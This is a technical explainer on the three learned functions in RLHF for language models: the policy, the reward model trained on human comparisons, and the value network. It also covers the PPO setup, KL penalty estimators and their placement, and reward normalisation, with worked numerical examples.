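# The policy, reward and value networks in reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models

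## Text generation as a decision problem, and the three functions that RLHF learns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgments of its output. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula, but a person can compare two answers and say which is better. They turn these comparisons into a numerical score, then adjust the model so that its responses score higher. The method involves three learned functions: a policy, which writes the text; a reward model, which scores a finished response; and a value function, which predicts that score while the response is still incomplete.

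OpenAI used the best-known version of RLHF to train InstructGPT, a set of models built from GPT-3 that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researchers trained GPT-3 on responses that contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much one batch can change the probability of a sampled token, updated the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

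According to Ouyang and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues developed the approach in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, learning the reward from people's comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, to continue text in a given style and to summarize. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on summarizing Reddit posts, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and used a separate network for the value function. InstructGPT extended the method to the range of requests that customers typically send to a language model.

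Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which follows training recipes into 2026, describes later pipelines with many more rounds, including reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. The program replaces the reward model, so the score doesn't depend on human preferences. Much of the recent research on value functions comes from this setting, and its findings may not apply to a reward learned from people.

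### Tokens, hidden vectors and two kinds of output layer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used has 774 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Like nearly all language models, it is a transformer, a network that turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (36 in this case). Within each layer, each position takes in information from earlier positions but not later ones. At each position, the last layer produces a hidden vector (1,280 numbers in this model) that depends on all the text up to that point.

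The network's output depends on its last layer. To write text, it needs an unembedding layer, which turns the hidden vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. With GPT-2's dimensions, the unembedding layer has about 64 million weights. To rate text, developers replace it with a scalar head, a linear layer that turns the hidden vector's 1,280 numbers into a single number and needs only 1,280 weights, plus perhaps a constant. Stiennon and colleagues gave this head random starting weights and kept the rest of the fine-tuned model.

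One pretrained model can initialize every network in the pipeline. The reward model and the value network have the same architecture, but developers read a number from the reward model only once, at the end of the response, and from the value network at every position. Because no hidden vector depends on later tokens, a single pass over a finished response yields a value prediction for each of its prefixes.

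### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out the usual translation to text. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the response, where $y_T$ is the end-of-sequence token that closes it. The state at step $t$ is the prompt with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token:

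$$s_t = (x, y_0, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t.$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the state has to hold the whole text. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that when a phrase ends in "brown", that word alone contains too little of the history to serve as a state.

Each action appends one token to the state, so $s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$. Choosing a token therefore determines the next state exactly, whereas a robot's push does not determine exactly where a cart will end up. All the randomness in a response comes from sampling its tokens. An episode runs from the prompt to the end-of-sequence token, $(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T, a_T)$, and a response sampled during training is called a rollout. Transitions are this simple only when there is one prompt and one response. *Turn-PPO* (2025) observes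 that in longer exchanges, a whole block of outside text enters the state between one response and the next, and the mixture of small and large steps makes values harder to learn.

The policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the next token given the state. Multiplying its probabilities gives the probability of a whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

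The reward is zero until the response is complete, and then it is the reward model's score $R(x,y)$:

$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = R(x, y).$$

In practice each token also carries a small deduction, the KL penalty, for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The return is the sum of rewards from a given token to the end:

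$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

Textbook reinforcement learning usually shrinks later rewards by a discount factor below 1. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues set the factor to 1, and nearly everyone in RLHF has followed them. Lambert explains that the score applies to the whole response, so discounting would give early tokens less credit just because they come early.

The value function is the expected return from an unfinished response if the current policy completes it:

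$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t \,\right].$$

Finally, the advantage measures how much better a chosen token turned out than the value function expected at that point:

$$A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t),$$

where the value after the end-of-sequence token is zero. In a general decision process this formula would need an average over possible next states. Here there is only one.

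For example, suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, each word is one token, and the policy always begins "The capital of Australia is". It then writes "Canberra" with probability 0.7 or "Sydney" with probability 0.3, and stops. The reward model scores the correct answer +1 and the wrong one −1, and there is no KL penalty. Before the policy names the city, the value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. After "Sydney", the value drops to −1, so the advantage of that token is −1.4. The advantage of "Canberra" is +0.6. The opening words each have an advantage of zero, because the value stays at 0.4 as the policy writes them.

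Nobody can compute this sum for a real model. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are more than 10<sup>112</sup> possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length that Ziegler and colleagues used in their style tasks. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes that advantages for language models must be estimated from a finite number of rollouts. The value network, often called the critic, supplies the predictions for such estimates.

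### One decision per response, or one per token

The same task can be described more simply as a single decision. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up "a bandit environment", after the one-armed bandits in casinos. The state is the prompt alone, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends after one step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a natural description of generative models, since deterministic transitions leave no dynamics to explore. It also matches the data, since the contractors compared whole responses and so the reward model learned to score whole responses.

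Researchers, however, optimize the policy token by token. The InstructGPT researchers applied the KL penalty at each token and trained a value function, and Stiennon and colleagues state that each time step is one token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call it "an interesting contradiction" that researchers treat the task as a bandit problem when learning the reward but as a sequence of decisions when optimizing the policy.

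*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) derives the gradient of the token-level objective, assuming deterministic transitions and no discounting, and arrives back at the bandit problem. It concludes that the resemblance to full reinforcement learning is only apparent. This seems right as a claim about the objective. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so weighting the response by its reward is the same as weighting each of its tokens by that reward.

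But training uses a gradient estimated from a limited batch of samples, and estimates with the same average can differ greatly in noise. Lambert shows that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the state from the return leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and that a well-chosen quantity reduces the variance of the estimate. The choice of view determines the states for which such a quantity can be defined.

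Under the bandit view, the prompt is the only state. The value function reduces to a single number per prompt, $V^{\pi}(x)$, the average score of the policy's responses to it. Subtracting that number from a response's score gives one advantage, which every token in the response shares. Methods such as GRPO and RLOO work this way and need no value network, because they estimate $V^{\pi}(x)$ by sampling several responses to the same prompt and averaging their rewards.

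In the Australian example, a response that names Sydney would put −1.4 on all of its tokens, including the five words before the city name. A response that names Canberra would put +0.6 on the same five words. Over many samples these values cancel, since 0.7 × 0.6 equals 0.3 × 1.4, but in a small batch they usually leave a remainder that adds noise to the update. Under the token-level view, with an accurate value function, the opening words get zero and "Sydney" gets the whole −1.4.

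The two sets of numbers are related. Adding up the token-level advantages of one response makes all the intermediate values cancel in pairs, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) = R(x, y) - V^{\pi}(x).$$

The right-hand side is the bandit advantage. The value at the prompt therefore sets the total advantage, and the values at later positions divide it among the tokens. Only the token-level view includes those later positions, so a value function can divide the advantage within a response only in that view.

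All of this assumes that the values are correct, but a trained network makes errors, and an error at one position moves credit to the wrong token. PPO has a setting for how far it relies on the network's predictions. *Trust the Critic More* (2026), which concerns tasks with a checker, describes the two extremes. At one, the observed score drives the update and the value function is only a baseline. At the other, the advantages of all but the last token depend entirely on the network's predictions. According to the paper, PPO-based RLHF usually uses a setting close to the first.

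### The four networks

During PPO, the three learned functions and the reference policy make up four networks. The table shows the arrangement Stiennon and colleagues used, which Ouyang and colleagues largely kept.

| Network | Input | Output | Starting weights | Training signal | Frozen during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Prompt and tokens so far | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | SFT model | Advantages of the sampled tokens | No |
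| Reference policy | Prompt and tokens so far | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | SFT model | None after SFT | Yes |
| Reward model | Prompt and finished response | One number, read at the end-of-sequence token | SFT model with a new scalar head | Human comparisons, before PPO | Yes |
| Value network | Prompt and tokens so far | One number at every position | Reward model | Returns from rollouts | No |

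The reward model and the value network are easy to confuse because each is a transformer with a scalar head, and the value network starts as a copy of the reward model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes them by their inputs: the reward model evaluates complete responses, and the value network estimates future value from partial ones. The value of a partial response also depends on the policy. If training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.7 to 0.9, the value of the unfinished sentence rises from 0.4 to 0.8, while the scores of the two finished answers stay at +1 and −1. The value network therefore has to keep learning as long as the policy changes, while the reward model can stay fixed.

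Some projects differ from the table. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during reinforcement learning in the runs where they kept collecting comparisons. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic in many implementations is only a value head attached to the policy, so one transformer produces both the token probabilities and the value predictions.

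## Setting up the policy and its frozen reference copy

A pretrained language model can serve as a policy without any new parts. Researchers call the scores from its unembedding layer logits. With $z_a$ as the logit of token $a$, the softmax function gives

$$\pi(a \mid s_t) = \frac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b)},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights behind the logits and leaves the architecture alone.

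The probability of a whole response is a product of many numbers below 1. If each of 48 tokens has probability 0.3, the response has a probability of about 10<sup>−25</sup>. Programs therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

In this case the sum is −57.8. One pass over the finished response gives every term, because the program can look up the log-probability of the token the policy sampled at each position.

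### Starting from a fine-tuned model

A policy with random weights would practically never write a sentence, because it has 50,257 possible tokens to choose from at every step. The reward model would be scoring only gibberish, so its scores would carry almost no information about which tokens to prefer. A supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations, so its samples are readable and differ in ways that people can judge. According to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the SFT model is usually both the starting point and the reference policy.

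The starting point also affects the behavior that training reinforces. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarizer from plain GPT-2 and another from a version already trained on example summaries. On Reddit posts, the first copied whole sentences 71% of the time and the second 6%. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model and found that 26 of the first model's were accurate, compared with 11 of the second's. Labelers preferred the first model in 80% of comparisons. One explanation the researchers offer is that plain GPT-2 sometimes copied, was accurate when it did, and so earned reward for copying.

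### Settings that change the distribution

Reinforcement learning relies on knowing how likely the policy was to sample each token in a rollout. Several ordinary settings can make the recorded probabilities wrong.

The sampling temperature is the number by which the program divides all logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. At 0.7, the probability of "Canberra" in the earlier example rises from 0.70 to 0.77. If a program samples at this temperature but computes log-probabilities from the undivided logits, the log-probabilities will be for a different distribution from the one that produced the text. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this mismatch by building the temperature into the model. They divided the initial model's logits by 0.7 for the style tasks and Reddit summaries, and by 0.5 for news summaries, then sampled and trained at temperature 1.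 Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which describes a reproduction of their code, reports that in an informal test without the division, the policy moved away from the reference faster than expected and performance deteriorated. The original code also sampled from the entire vocabulary. Cutting off unlikely tokens would create a similar mismatch unless the program accounted for it.

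Dropout, a technique that zeroes random activations during training, gives the same text a different log-probability on each pass. PPO uses the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. This ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update, but dropout changes it. Dropout also makes the measured distance from the reference copy unreliable. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarization work with open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and turned dropout off in all three training stages.

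Sequences in a batch need equal lengths, so programs fill up the short ones with a padding token. GPT-2 has no official padding token, and many programmers reuse the end-of-sequence token. Huang and colleagues advise against this, because SFT code ignores padding when it computes the loss. If the two tokens are the same, the code also ignores the end-of-sequence token, and the model would not learn to stop. A response that never ends also lacks the token at which the reward model's score is read. When they used two distinct tokens, their trained models learned to end their summaries. Padding should also leave the real tokens' logits unchanged, so Hugging Face masks it out and adjusts the position numbers.

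### The log-ratio and the KL penalty

The reference policy writes nothing during training. The program runs each finished rollout through it and records the log-probability that it assigns to each token. The per-token log-ratio is the difference between the two models:

$$\ell_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Suppose a token had probability 0.30 under the policy and 0.20 under the reference. The log-ratio is log 1.5, or 0.405. The penalty multiplies this by a coefficient $\beta$, which was 0.02 for InstructGPT, so it lowers the reward by 0.0081. If the two probabilities were swapped, the log-ratio would be −0.405 and the reward would rise by 0.0081.

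Single tokens can earn a bonus, but the average over the policy's own samples is never negative. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{T} \ell_t \right].$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is zero only when their distributions agree, as they do before the first update. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the reference gives each 0.5, the log-ratios are +0.336 and −0.511. Their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is 0.082 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

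With the penalty included, the rewards from the previous section become

$$r_t = -\beta\, \ell_t \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = R(x,y) - \beta\, \ell_T.$$

Over a whole response they add up to $R(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$.

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. It also acts as an entropy bonus that favors spreading probability over several responses. In their style tasks, it was also part of the goal, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

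The penalty reduces the reward as the policy moves away from the reference copy, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move. Huang and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05, and two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models ended about 50 and 85 nats from the reference, so the penalty subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward. The penalized reward was still higher in these runs. Yet GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy had begun to leave out the spaces between words.

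### The best policy under the penalty

The penalized objective has an exact solution for each prompt. Consider the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

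(Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy without a separate reward model, starts from this equation.) Substituting it into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes $\pi^*$ as the reference policy tilted toward high-reward responses.

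Two responses that are equally likely under the reference might have rewards of 1 and 0. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, the better response has a weight of $e^{2} = 7.39$ and the other has a weight of 1, so the better response has a probability of 0.881. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, its weight is $e^{10}$ and its probability is 0.99995.

Only the size of the reward relative to $\beta$ matters, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the original language model. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward gap of 1 between two responses would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The optimal policy would therefore almost always write its top-scoring response. Real policies presumably stay more varied because training stops long before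 they reach that optimum.

Ziegler and colleagues measured how close PPO comes to the optimum on a task where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They estimated the best reward attainable at each KL by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by $\exp(R/\beta)$, which was practical only at small KL values. After 2 million training continuations, PPO's reward was still well below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

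### Choosing beta

Researchers choose $\beta$ by experiment. Ziegler and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. But they noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

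$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left( \frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2 \right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

The clip limits the relative error to between -0.2 and 0.2. The KL target was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. If the measured KL is 9 and the target is 6, the relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. No single adjustment can change $\beta$ by more than that, so doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. The small steps prevent one noisy batch from changing the penalty much.

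### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

The penalty described so far is part of the reward. The program treats it as a fixed number, like the reward model's score, and the policy update uses the combined reward. The alternative is to add an estimate of the KL to the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes, and compute its gradient by automatic differentiation. GRPO popularized this version.

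The two placements generally give different gradients. The policy's weights affect the KL in two ways: they set the log-ratio of a given response, and they determine which responses the policy samples. For any estimate $K$ whose average is the KL,

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla K\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[K\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

A penalty in the loss supplies only the first term, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling step. A penalty in the reward supplies only the second term. Whether one term is enough depends on the estimator. The table uses the token with probabilities 0.30 and 0.20 to compare three common estimators, which OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described in a blog post.

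| Estimator | Formula | Value for the example token | Average equals the KL? | Gradient if placed in the reward | Gradient if placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $\ell$ | 0.405 | Yes | Correct | Zero on average |
| K2 | $\ell^2/2$ | 0.082 | No | Wrong | Correct for a single decision |
| K3 | $e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$ | 0.072 | Yes | Wrong | That of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ |

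K3 is K1 plus a term that averages zero and usually reduces noise. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating K1 produces noise and no penalty. Differentiating K3 restrains the policy, but only through the added term, and it minimizes a KL with the two distributions swapped. (They call the swapped version "reverse KL", while other papers use that name for the original.) *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes reporting K3's value while using K2's gradient.

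Swapping the distributions changes the optimum. Tang and Munos give it as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - R(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-response example, the probability of the better response would be 0.81 instead of 0.88 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and 0.95 instead of 0.99995 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The swapped penalty therefore leaves far more probability on the worse response when $\beta$ is small.

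Even K2 in the loss gives an incomplete gradient when the program applies it token by token. An early token affects which states the policy reaches later, and therefore the later log-ratios. Tang and Munos show that the full gradient weights each token by the sum of log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. A K1 penalty in the reward produces this weighting automatically, because the return sums all later rewards.

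The practical effect of this is less settled. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems with a checker. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at the same KL. They suggest that the two divergences are nearly equal while the policy stays close to the reference. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, whose distribution was initially far from its own, K3 made little progress but the correct gradient worked.

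Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 and K3 in both placements, again on math with a checker, and found larger differences. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. A short calculation for a single decision suggests why K3 fails in the reward. The penalty's gradient there is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ minus the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. These nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference, so the penalty does very little to keep it close.

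Training was stable with both K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward gave better models. For Qwen2.5-7B at a $\beta$ of 0.05, its average relative gain over K3 in the loss was 6% on math and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% on math and 4% on science. Tang and Munos used a $\beta$ at least 50 times smaller, so the penalty contributed less to each update, which may be why they saw so little difference.

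Neither comparison used a reward learned from people. Still, putting K1 in the reward worked best in Shah and colleagues' tests, and RLHF with PPO has done this since 2019, so RLHF projects have no reason to change it based on these results. The gradient is exactly correct only when the current policy generated the samples. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch, so every update after the first used text generated by a slightly different policy.

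K1 remains noisy because it uses only the token that the policy sampled. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an estimator that instead computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position. Both networks already produce these distributions, but computing the exact KL requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every position.

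### Training without a penalty

Some recent projects drop the KL penalty and so don't need the reference network. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models on math problems with long chains of reasoning, uses a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, with no KL term. *DAPO* argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from the initial model, but training for long reasoning moves it far anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary.

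Experiments by Shah and colleagues partly support this. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave better results when the current policy generated the samples. Many large projects instead train asynchronously, where an older copy of the policy generates responses while the current one learns. In highly asynchronous runs, training was unstable without a penalty, but a $\beta$ of 0.005 stabilized it, whether the penalty was applied as K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

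Other methods compromise between a fixed reference and none. Lambert notes that the reference can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average as the reference. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) modified the penalty to allow more exploration at the few "critical tokens" that decide the outcome. This made training more efficient, though they tested it only on a small model doing simple arithmetic.

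The argument for dropping the penalty is much weaker when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. A correct answer to a math problem stays correct however far the policy has moved, but a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if that score is due to an error in the reward model.

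## Training the reward model from human comparisons

A reward model starts as a language model because, as Ziegler and colleagues put it, it needs to understand language. With a scalar head in place of the unembedding layer, its score is

$$R(x,y) = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden vector at the end-of-sequence token, $w$ holds the head's weights and $b$ is a constant. Training changes both the head and the transformer beneath it.

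The head has no pretrained weights to copy, so Huang and colleagues drew its initial weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden vector $h$. For GPT-2, with $d = 1{,}280$, the standard deviation is 0.028. If the entries of $h$ are around 1 in size, so are the untrained scores. The paper by Stiennon and colleagues gives the standard deviation as $1/(d+1)$, which would make the initial scores about 36 times smaller, but their code uses the square root.

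Reward models usually start from the SFT model, but InstructGPT's final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets. Ouyang and colleagues say the reasons for this choice were mostly historical and report similar results when starting from the SFT model or plain GPT-3.

### Reading the score at the last token

To find the score, the program looks for the first padding token and steps back one place, which should land on the end-of-sequence token. Huang and colleagues also printed the numbers at the other positions, for a summary scored by a 1-billion-parameter reward model. These are some of them:

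| Token | "Be" | "en" | "with" | "GF" | "for" | … | "leave" | "me" | "alone" | "?" | End of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4.87 | −4.47 | −5.85 | −4.99 | −7.04 | … | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Only the 0.65 is a score. The training loss uses the output at the end-of-sequence token and ignores the rest. Training does change the hidden vectors at earlier positions, since later positions draw on them, but it never gives the head a target there. The −7.04 at "for" is therefore a by-product and doesn't mean that the word was a bad choice. The researchers found that the outputs before the end were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model they examined. (A value network that starts from these weights has to learn what the numbers should be.)

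To handle responses that never end, Huang and colleagues always sampled 53 tokens, cut the text at the first end-of-sequence token, and gave the response a fixed score of −1 if there was none.

### From a choice to a loss

Ziegler and colleagues first asked people to rate responses with an absolute number, but people couldn't make fine distinctions consistently. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers. But a comparison shows only which response a person preferred, so training needs a formula that connects scores to choices.

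Nearly every project uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a positive strength, $e^{R(x,y)}$, and makes the probability of winning equal to that response's share of the total. If $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_w)}}{e^{R(x,y_w)} + e^{R(x,y_l)}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l),$$

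where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The gap $\Delta$ is the log-odds that a labeler prefers $y_w$.

Training looks for the weights under which the labelers' actual choices are most probable. This is the same as minimizing the average of

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta),$$

which *From Approximation to Emergence* describes as logistic regression on reward differences. The gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla R(x,y_w) - \nabla R(x,y_l)\big).$$

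Each step of training raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, with a strength of $1-\sigma(\Delta)$.

Suppose the network gives the preferred response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.690. The loss is 0.371 and the gradient factor is 0.310. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the gap would be −0.8 and the gradient factor would be 0.690.

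| Gap | Probability of the labeler's choice | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The formula gives the largest gradient to pairs that the network scores in the opposite order from the label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models that answer in a single pass, instead describes the gradient as largest for pairs with similar scores. Some of the pairs scored in the opposite order are errors by the network and others are labeling mistakes, but the loss treats both the same way, so a wrong label on an obvious pair produces nearly the maximum gradient.

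### More than two responses

A labeler has to read the prompt before judging anything, and this effort is the same for two responses or for nine. Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed people four responses and asked for the best. With $y_b$ as the chosen one, their loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{R(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{R(x,y_i)}}.$$

With only two responses, this loss would be the Bradley–Terry loss. If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the other three score 0.4, 0 and −0.5, its predicted probability of being chosen is 0.517 and the loss is 0.659. The choice gives no information about how the other three rank against each other.

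InstructGPT's labelers instead ranked every response. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. At first, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from one ranking are highly correlated and each response could appear in $K-1$ separate updates. So they treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element:

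$$L = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big).$$

The network now learns from each response in one update per pass through the data. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also saves computation, because nine responses need nine forward passes, while 36 separate pairs would need 72. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs prevents long rankings from dominating. The researchers dropped ties, so a batch of 64 prompts held at most 2,304 comparisons.

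### An arbitrary offset for every prompt

The loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone leaves these differences unchanged:

$$\big[R(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[R(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l).$$

In the four-way loss, a factor of $e^{c(x)}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator, so no number of comparisons can determine the prompt's offset $c(x)$. The network still gives each prompt some offset, which depends on the starting weights and on side effects of training on other prompts.

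For example, the two responses to one prompt might score 5.2 and 4.4, and the two responses to another −2.8 and −3.6. Both gaps are 0.8, so both pairs have a loss of 0.371. The higher scores for the first prompt don't mean that its responses were better.

Before reinforcement learning, researchers normalize the scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted them so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with labelers' demonstrations. Huang and colleagues' code scores the whole SFT dataset and stores the mean as a constant in the head. Every score shifts by the same amount, so the gap between prompts doesn't change. If the four scores above were the whole dataset, their mean would be 0.8, and subtracting it would leave 4.4, 3.6, −3.6 and −4.4, which average 0.

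Ziegler and colleagues also divided the scores by their standard deviation, which can weaken the reward relative to the KL penalty. In the example, the standard deviation is 4.02, almost all of it due to the offsets. Dividing by it shrinks the useful gap within each prompt from 0.8 to 0.2, so the KL penalty has four times as much weight relative to the reward at the same $\beta$. The scores also no longer represent log-odds.

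Adding the same offset to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the best policy under the KL penalty. The offset multiplies the weight of each of those responses by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. During training, the value network has to learn each prompt's offset, and until it does, every response to a high-offset prompt looks better than expected. A group baseline removes the offset exactly, because all responses in a group share a prompt.

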